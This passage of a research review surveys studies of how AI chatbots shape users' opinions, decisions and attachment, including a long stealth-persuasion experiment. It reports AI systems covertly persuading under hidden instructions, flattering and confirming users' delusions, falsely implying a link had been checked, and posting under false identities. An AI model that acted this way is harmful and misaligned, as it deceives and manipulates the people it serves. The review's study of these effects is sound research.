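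The interviews suggest how this happens. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions that criticized it because, he said, they "weren't wrong". Others accepted a general claim and then added an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues connect this with self-persuasion, the finding that people are more influenced by arguments they produce or elaborate themselves than by other people's. They say their work is not strictly causal, and they did not measure whether the people who elaborated most also changed their opinions most.

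A sense of obligation to the assistant seems a less likely explanation. The researchers had presented it as a tool in 2023, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. This is some evidence against the social-script explanation, although people who follow a script without thinking would not mention it.

An experiment could separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading by showing all participants the same suggestions and requiring half of the participants to argue the opposite view. That half should move away from the suggested view if people come to believe what they write, but still move towards it if the suggested arguments are what persuades them.

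### Two kinds of warning

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach detectably reduced the shift in opinion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, however, partisan warnings reduced ChatGPT's influence by about a quarter.

One difference is how specific the warnings were. Williams-Ceci says hers simply alerted people that the suggestions were biased, and Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning, which didn't give the direction of the bias, also had almost no effect, but telling people that the AI leaned towards the other party worked.

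Autocomplete may also be harder to resist than a debate, whatever warning the user sees. People who saw the partisan warnings argued more with ChatGPT, but a writing assistant gives the user no argument to answer, and she has already read a suggestion by the time she rejects it. Once she has put its idea into her own words, she may no longer connect it with a biased source. Participants interviewed by Bhat and colleagues felt in control because they could always delete or edit the text, and one cited the suggestions he had turned down as proof that the assistant had not influenced him. Some participants did resist, including one who found the suggestions too positive about social media and wrote a more negative post in reply, much as people who saw the partisan warnings argued with ChatGPT.

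A third possibility is that the autocomplete warning had a modest effect that the experiment missed. A warning that removed a quarter of a half-point shift would change answers by only about 0.12 points. If the 1,097 participants had been in four equal groups, and their answers had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 0.17 points either way. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that interval, but perhaps not enough to distinguish such an effect from none.

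It is easier to understand why the explanation after writing failed. People learned that the suggestions had been slanted only after they had written their own post on the subject. The correction that worked in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues also rebutted the specific false claims. Learning that a source was biased gives readers a reason to doubt the view they have formed, but not a reason to adopt a different one, as a rebuttal does.

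Giving autocomplete users a partisan warning would show whether the wording or the setting matters more. Williams-Ceci suspects that timing also matters and that warnings may have to appear beside the suggestions while people write.

### Summaries of historical events

A summary can be slanted without containing a false sentence, through what it emphasizes and how it describes the people involved. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared the slant GPT-4o introduced unprompted with slants the researchers requested. The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o.

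For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice.

| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
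|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, but the evidence for it is weaker. Their effect was statistically significant across all participants but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis found moderate support for no effect in each group. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives.

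The experiment also depends on Wikipedia as a standard of neutrality. The midpoint between readers' average opinions after reading the two deliberately slanted versions is about 3.52. Readers of the default summary averaged roughly 0.05 points to the liberal side of that midpoint, and readers of Wikipedia roughly 0.05 points to the conservative side. The midpoint may not be neutral, since one slant may have been stronger than the other, so the averages alone cannot show which source was slanted. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events had a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

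The researchers chose events that few people know much about. In Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell says that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about the attacks. He calls the differences modest and says they might add up over many uses of a chatbot, though a single reading cannot test this.

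The default summary is the clearest case so far of text that influences readers even though nobody instructed the model to influence them. A reader looking up a strike would not expect the summary to be written with that aim. The experiment varied the texts but not what readers believed about their purpose, so it does not show what would happen if readers suspected a slant.

### Answers to searches

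Searching for information is closer to ordinary chatbot use than reading a prepared summary is, because the user asks about a question she may not have settled. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who interacted with politically biased models changed their opinions and budget allocations in line with the bias, regardless of the party they supported. The budget task matters because participants had to apply their views to a choice instead of only rating a policy.

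*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested slanted answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answers that favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant had a strong effect on attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

This design comes closer to separating agreeable manner from one-sided content than the conversation experiments did, since a supportive chatbot in those experiments usually also gave different facts. Both sets of results indicate that content matters more than manner. A flattering tone also seems to have had some direct influence, assuming it did not change how the answers presented the facts.

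The slant and the tone both had less effect on participants who had already encountered ranked-choice voting. Karell expected something similar of readers who know a historical event well. The slanted information had more influence on people who believed in the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective or accurate than people. Surprisingly, it had less influence on those who already trusted AI. Trusting AI in general may therefore differ from believing that a machine has no bias, although the researchers did not assign either belief at random.

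### Following personal advice

People who ask for advice expect a recommendation, and they usually assume it is meant to help them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined what people do with such advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group discussed hobbies. The researchers did not slant the model towards any particular recommendation, but they varied how concrete and how safety-minded its advice should be, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

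Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had apparently received suggestions about their hobbies. The 16-point difference does not directly measure the AI's influence, because the groups received different kinds of advice. Someone who reported following advice to exercise more might also have done so without it. To measure the AI's influence, researchers would have to give people with the same problem different recommendations and record what they did.

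More than 60 percent of participants reported acting on advice that another model rated as high-stakes, meaning that it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent followed the advice, the lowest share for any level of severity. The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from a language model and should be treated with caution. Since everyone received this warning, its effect can't be measured, but most people followed the advice despite it.

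Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who said they had followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, a small gain like those from personal data in the political experiments. Telling the model to make its advice more concrete had no detectable effect. People who received more suggestions relative to the length of the conversation were more likely to say they had followed the advice, but more suggestions also give a person more chances to follow at least one.

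A manual review found that only 0.09 percent of the model's messages might have contained harmful advice, and Luettgau and colleagues had blocked those before participants saw them. But the researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being from the advice compared with talking about hobbies.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied repeated advice by having 992 people discuss relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had either no personal information, a summary of earlier conversations or a profile from a questionnaire. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalization. All participants used a chatbot, so random assignment supports conclusions about the kinds of personalization but not about the effect of repeated use.

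In an earlier trial with 119 people, the model also escalated the emotional content of some conversations, which nobody had intended. The researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main study. A user of a commercial chatbot would have no comparable check, and might take the heightened emotion as a sign of how serious her problem was.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

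A model can influence people's moral judgements even when it has no consistent position. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT gave highly inconsistent moral advice but that the advice still changed people's judgements. The inconsistency came from the model rather than from a slant the researchers had designed. People were influenced even when they knew the adviser was a chatbot. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, 80 percent believed that they would not be influenced themselves, while 67 percent thought the same of others.

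*Justification optional*, a study of 1,269 people by the same team, found that people did not accept advice more readily when it came with reasons. The researchers varied whether the advice included an ethical justification and whether participants believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser, and the result held for both sources. They suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, so a person torn between two options may welcome being told which to choose.

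Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) obtained a similar result in three studies of everyday dilemmas, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them equally well. When participants talked to a real model, neither its past performance nor how much they trusted it affected its influence. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although patently absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

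These results seem to conflict with the debunking experiments, where the chatbot lost most of its effect when it could not use evidence. The difference may lie in what people need from the text. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory already has reasons for it, and just telling her she is wrong does not answer them. A recommendation can settle a dilemma without adding any reasons, because the person facing it can usually think of some on both sides. She may also assume that the adviser has good reasons for the recommendation, even if none are given.

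Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice on its own and accept it if it seems good enough. If so, absurd reasons matter because they show that the advice is bad. This check would do little against an inconsistent model, since each answer can look sensible by itself. A user could notice the inconsistency by asking the same question several times, but someone who wants help with a decision has little reason to ask again after getting an answer.

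## Experiments over weeks of ordinary use

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions after a single session on a topic the researchers had chosen. In ordinary use, people may never bring up the subject on which somebody wants to persuade them, so these results could overstate a chatbot's influence. But people may talk to the same chatbot every day for months and come to trust it, so the results could also understate its influence.

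### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by doing this more subtly. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice. They then emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to the platform.

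In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income. It had to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences making its case. It could do this only once per conversation.

The other 1,738 people used the same platform without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot during the final survey, while everyone else who took the survey had a conversation about autumn. About 81 percent of each group took the survey. Users chose their own topics throughout the eight weeks. The researchers paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which may have increased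 their use of the platform.

| | Stealth persuasion over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income, in conversations that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of "trying to persuade me", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
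| Increase in ratings of bias, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The interval for the stealth effect runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations. Stealth persuasion therefore probably had some effect, but even the highest plausible value is about a fifth of the overt effect. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

### Rare exposure and weak effect

The stealth effect could be small because few users saw the arguments or because the arguments had little effect on those who did. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. The share eventually reached 60 percent, but the chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

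Dividing the average effect by the share of people reached gives a rough effect per exposed person:

0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations.

This calculation assumes that the instruction could change opinions only by bringing up basic income, and so had no effect on the other 40 percent. It also assumes that the chatbot would not have raised the subject without the instruction.

Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition that counted people as exposed only if the chatbot had argued its assigned side to them. When it was supposed to argue against basic income, it often began by describing the benefits. The instruction raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. If the more hedged mentions also changed opinions, the 0.068 estimate is too high.

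The average effect was 0.034. If rare exposure had been the only problem, it would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18. Rare exposure accounts for about a twofold reduction, and a weaker effect among those exposed accounts for a further factor of about five. The second factor is uncertain, but it would be 2.6 even at the top of the interval.

The effect may be weak partly because a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else give a user little to think about and no particular reason to reply. Timing may also matter, because the effect of a conversation fades and the researchers measured the overt effect immediately. About a quarter of users had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14, or two-fifths of the overt effect. However, the researchers chose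 this comparison after seeing the data, and the estimate falls to 0.087 with a seven-day window.

More exposure did not clearly lead to more persuasion. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would offer. In the stealth group, the third with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move further. This is weak evidence that repetition makes no difference, because if every such conversation had the same small effect, the average opinion shifts would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for the experiment to detect.

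In a side experiment, the researchers tested whether the platform could persuade anyone. During the familiarization period, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to about 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

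The chatbot in the side experiment was also instructed to conceal its aim, yet its effect was about five times that of the stealth persuasion on basic income. Hiding the aim therefore does not by itself make persuasion weak. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the topics differed and the side experiment had no group without an instruction, but they suggest that the effect depends heavily on whether the user is discussing the topic at all.

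### What users noticed

Velez and colleagues asked users how strongly they agreed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The stealth group's average rating was 0.13 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale, which could mean that almost everyone became slightly more suspicious or that about one user in fifteen moved by two points. The stealth group was also a little less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, but sent about as many messages and trusted the platform as much as other users did. Everyone had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so they may have been more alert to persuasion than ordinary users.

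People were much more likely to see the overt chatbot as persuasive and biased, and it changed their opinions about ten times as much. But the overt conversation also kept to one subject, contained about four times as much argument and took place just before participants answered the final questions, so the result doesn't show whether noticing an aim to persuade helps or hinders persuasion. Participants might have changed their minds even more if they had not noticed the aim. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, partisan warnings removed about a quarter of ChatGPT's influence, and a loss of that size would be hidden here by the effect of so much extra argument.

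To isolate the effect of perceived intent, researchers would have to give all participants the same kind of conversation and tell only a random subset that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds.

### Four weekly conversations on one subject

The Talk2AI project studied repeated conversations that stayed on one topic. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their position, then exchanged ten messages with the model. In the first three rounds, the website offered them ready-made ways to question the model's claims.

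After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. People who began strongly convinced rarely became much less so, and conviction ratings typically changed by only about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Yet many participants reported that the conversations had changed their views a good deal.

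People who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, and this correlation was stronger than for any other trait. People also reported more change if they were more agreeable, were more extraverted or took more pleasure in demanding thinking. The correlation with trust fits the idea that readers judge the source. Some people may also have been persuaded by examining the arguments, the central route in the elaboration likelihood model, which would explain why those who enjoy demanding thinking reported more change.

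The paper's title overstates this evidence. Carrillo and colleagues asked about conviction only after each conversation, so they could not detect any drop during the first one. They also had no control group. The traits predict how much people said they had changed, and agreeable people may simply be more willing to say that a conversation changed their minds. Carrillo and colleagues themselves treat these answers more as a sense of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting change. About a third of the people invited completed all four conversations, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

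Velez and colleagues could better test the role of trust, because they recorded users' trust before the stealth persuasion began and compared their later opinions with a control group's. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who did not. The difference is in the same direction as the Talk2AI result but could easily be due to chance.

### Attachment after a month

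Repeated use may change how people feel about a chatbot even if their political opinions don't change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity while it writes. Replies from the warm versions included humour, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experience, while replies from the cold versions were formal and impersonal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector was difficult for users to override.

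In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points on average) and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points). Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. A month of conversations with warm versions did not detectably improve participants' emotional or social health.

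Warm versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month, participants who had used them rated AI 11.0 points higher on how conscious it seems and 4.9 points higher on whether it really is conscious, although most still thought it was not. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The warm versions had no significant effect on whether they believed AI really is conscious (0.9 points). A single-session experiment would thus have overestimated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot over time and missed its effect on whether they believe AI is conscious.

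At the end of the month-long trial, 44 percent of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, so something beyond politeness seems to have developed. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short trial.

Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Their closest measure was reliance, which combined acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Participants assigned to emotional topics relied on it more than those assigned to politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, much as Akbulut and colleagues found in their five-day study.

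Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up more emotionally dependent on it, meaning they felt they needed it and disliked being without it. They were also lonelier and saw less of other people. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it.

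The direction of these relationships is uncertain, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely or attached people may chat longer. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, when dependence could already have affected it. They randomly assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show what four weeks without one would have done. Dependence was low for most people, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week.

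The two trials' results on personal conversations seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Kirk and colleagues found more attachment with emotional topics than with politics. The different comparison groups may explain this, since people who could talk about anything may also have chosen personal topics.

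*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covered a longer period, about a year, but did not use random assignment. It followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers had to rely on a statistical correction for the rest.

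### Do laboratory effects carry over?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun, and such conversations are rare. They cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Simon likewise argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. In 1959, Hovland was already trying to explain why experiments found larger changes in attitude than surveys did.

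A company that made its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder might lose users. Velez and colleagues had a model write new answers to 437 of their users' real messages, with instructions to persuade openly. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored them 0.41 standard deviations lower than the stealthy answers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90 percent of it, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements don't involve conversation and polling errors have many causes, any of which could hide a small effect of AI.

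Tadepalli's evidence is more relevant. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7 percent replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the overt one about basic income, which moved the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, the campaign would have gained fewer than four votes per thousand people contacted. That may still be worth paying for. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter by AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods.

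The other reading of the evidence is that low exposure today does not limit what a willing listener can be led to believe. The stealth chatbot in the eight-week experiment could add only a sentence or two to conversations about something else, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether a theory is true, or what to do about her marriage, has chosen the topic and wants to hear the answer. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory believed it considerably more after a chatbot argued for it. Most participants in the advice study by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Such listeners are not rare. A third of the British adults in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

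Experiments may also understate AI's abilities because researchers have to follow ethical rules. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Raters hired by OpenAI placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly let AI accounts post on the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The two tests measured different things, so the gap does not show how much the deception helped. The people on the forum had also asked for someone to argue with them.

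Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the modest effects seen in the world and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's. This estimate covers many skills the experiments did not test, such as building relationships and attracting attention.

The two readings apply to different questions. A persuasive text's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves them, and an election depends on the average effect. But a small average can include large effects on a few people. If the instruction about basic income had moved 1 percent of users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would have been 0.01 standard deviations, too small for an experiment with 3,160 people to distinguish from zero.

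## Records of real conversations and reports of harm

If a chatbot strongly influences only a few of its users, researchers are more likely to find them by reading conversations than by comparing group averages. Surveys before and after a conversation show how far a user's opinion moved, but not which reply moved it or what the user wrote to prompt that reply. A transcript records the messages in order, though it doesn't show what the user believed beforehand or would have believed without the chatbot.

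### How users make sense of replies

Conversation analysts study recordings and transcripts of ordinary talk, including how people take turns, begin and end conversations, and deal with misunderstandings. They can often tell how someone understood a remark from what she says next, whereas questionnaires and interviews collect people's accounts of an interaction after it has ended. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 studies that applied conversation analysis or a closely related approach to AI systems, from robots to self-driving cars. Misunderstandings were one of the three main themes.

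People can find meaning even in replies that have none. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose participants thought they were trying a new kind of psychotherapy. They asked yes-or-no questions about personal matters, and the supposed therapist answered at random. Participants treated the answers as considered replies and often said they understood what the therapist had meant. Garfinkel thought they were doing what people ordinarily do to make sense of a conversation, but Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA, called similar behavior by its users delusional thinking.

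Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that ChatGPT leaves the user to do most of the repair, which is conversation analysts' term for fixing misunderstandings. In an exchange they staged with the GPT-3.5 version, the user says they dropped a violin on a bottle and "it broke". ChatGPT responds as if the violin broke. If the user then mentions being left with pieces of glass, ChatGPT gives advice about broken glass without acknowledging its mistake. If the user instead says that "the other thing" broke, ChatGPT apologizes but wrongly describes someone dropping a bottle. In both cases, a user who wanted advice about glass could carry on as if ChatGPT had understood.

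Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot follows cues in the user's wording without understanding them. In another exchange, it changed its answer about whether 9,791 is prime each time the user asked if it was sure. A few staged exchanges with an old model cannot settle whether language models understand anything, but *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that newer models also respond to repair unreliably, in ways that differ between models.

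Erdal's own study, a master's thesis, examines 24 natural conversations in which users noticed an error and pursued it over several turns. They come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with chatbots. In one from April 2023, a user who wants to improve a laptop's gaming performance asks ChatGPT to read the manual. ChatGPT says it has no access to the manual, and the user accepts this. The user then asks for the address of the manufacturer's support page, and ChatGPT readily supplies one that does not work.

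The user quotes the error message but adds only "I think that link is wrong", a gentle way to report an obvious failure. ChatGPT supplies another bad address, and the user says so more bluntly and suggests trying the Japanese site. When the third address also fails, the user stops asking and complains that a robot was supposed to make life easier, addressing ChatGPT as "mister". ChatGPT apologizes and falsely implies that it had checked the link before, saying the link may have changed since then.

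This user treated ChatGPT both as a faulty tool and as someone to blame. ChatGPT's earlier refusal had given the user reason to expect it to admit when it could not do something. A later survey might have recorded the user's annoyance, but not that refusal or the false explanation. The polite wording fits the social scripts explanation, but we cannot tell from a transcript whether the user was following a habit or believed that ChatGPT could take offence.

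Another exchange shows how a reader can come to attribute intent during a conversation. After getting several dead links from ChatGPT, a user asked whether it had made up fake websites. It said yes and apologized for misleading the user, who then reproached it. The user had suggested the motive in the question, and ChatGPT agreed with it. The conversation was not typical, because the user had also told ChatGPT at the start to play a self-aware character who invents answers.

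Seeing a mind in a chatbot can also make people resist it. Wardle, Brown and Scales, in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts from the 2024 debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues and found that some users called the chatbot naive or gullible. They argue that such judgements can make people reject what it says. Experiments that record only people's beliefs before and after a conversation would miss these judgements, though reading transcripts does not establish how much they affect belief.

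### Belief after every message

Researchers can supplement a transcript by asking readers for their opinion during the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 255 conversations with Americans. In the standard version, GPT-5 argued over four turns against the participant's position on a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". After each of its messages, participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100.

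A clustering program, which groups similar records, divided 84 participants into two groups. One group of 44 people moved an average of 4 points towards GPT-5's side, while the other 40 moved 44 points, shifting sharply early on and partly moving back later. A before-and-after survey would have shown an average shift of about 23 points, which describes neither group. But researchers choose how many groups such a program produces, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the division mostly reflects how far people moved. Responses may vary along a continuous range rather than reflect two types of reader.

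To look for what might explain the persuasion, the researchers had another model rate GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Among the 32 people in the standard condition, more appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion (p = 0.048), while appeals to logic and emotion had no clear association with it. Appeals to authority were also associated with less persuasion in 750 earlier debates from the study of GPT-4's conversational persuasiveness.

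This is weak evidence about why people changed their minds. In the smaller group, the estimates for authority and logic were almost the same (−0.097 and −0.091), so the data do not show that the two kinds of appeal work differently. GPT-5 chose its own appeals, and it may have cited authorities more when a participant was already resisting. If nearly all its messages contained reasoning, any effect of logic would also have been hard to detect. The result therefore does not contradict the experiments in which removing facts made chatbots less persuasive.

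Asking for a rating after every message may also affect the answers, since people may want to stick to the number they just gave. GPT-5 changed opinions significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, but the reported totals imply that this control group had only nine people.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated reader with a network of linked beliefs. For example, its opinion of social media might depend partly on whether it believes short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message into separate claims, and each claim slightly raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns. Another model rated this simulated reader 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary language model playing a reader.

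The ordinary model was sometimes far too easy to persuade. In one case, repeating that a claim was false moved its belief by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it. This is another reason to be cautious about simulated users like those in the study by Yan and colleagues. The network's advantage was small when the researchers compared its beliefs with those of real people who started from similar positions (an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145). The network also leaves out most social influences, such as trust built in a relationship, so its successes cannot show that those influences are unimportant.

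### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, can study many more conversations than outside researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It examined whether Claude might lead users away from their own judgement by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions and actions that should express their values. The study mostly measured the potential for these outcomes, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does next.

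A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations. In a test set, more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That test is lenient, because random ratings would fall within one level about 63 percent of the time on a scale with four equally common levels.

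| Pattern | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

The overall rates are low partly because about 40 percent of conversations were about software, and less than 1 percent of those showed moderate or severe potential for any of the three outcomes. The rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The estimates of actual harm may be too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

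Claude most often distorted reality by affirming what users already believed. The next most common distortion was false precision about things it could not know, including other people's thoughts. Inventing facts was less common. In severe cases, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" in response to stories of organized surveillance or users' claims to be prophets. Users typically sought such answers and built on them, and in most groups of conversations the distortion grew as the conversation continued. This looks like the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which agreement strengthens the opinion that prompted it. However, some users may have been just as convinced before they began.

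The study measured users' emotional attachment to Claude and whether they treated it as an authority. These were its closest measures of whether users thought Claude had feelings or wanted something from them, which it did not count directly. Some users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A transcript may not show whether such a user is playing a role. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when attachment or deference to Claude was stronger, but this correlation does not show that either one caused the harm.

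Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues similarly preferred the supportive chatbot. But some people who sent personal messages written by Claude said afterward that the messages didn't sound like them and that they should have trusted their intuition. Users who approve of a conversation at the time may therefore still regret its influence later. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who rate conversations may also have changed.

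### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the users came through a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. About 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o.

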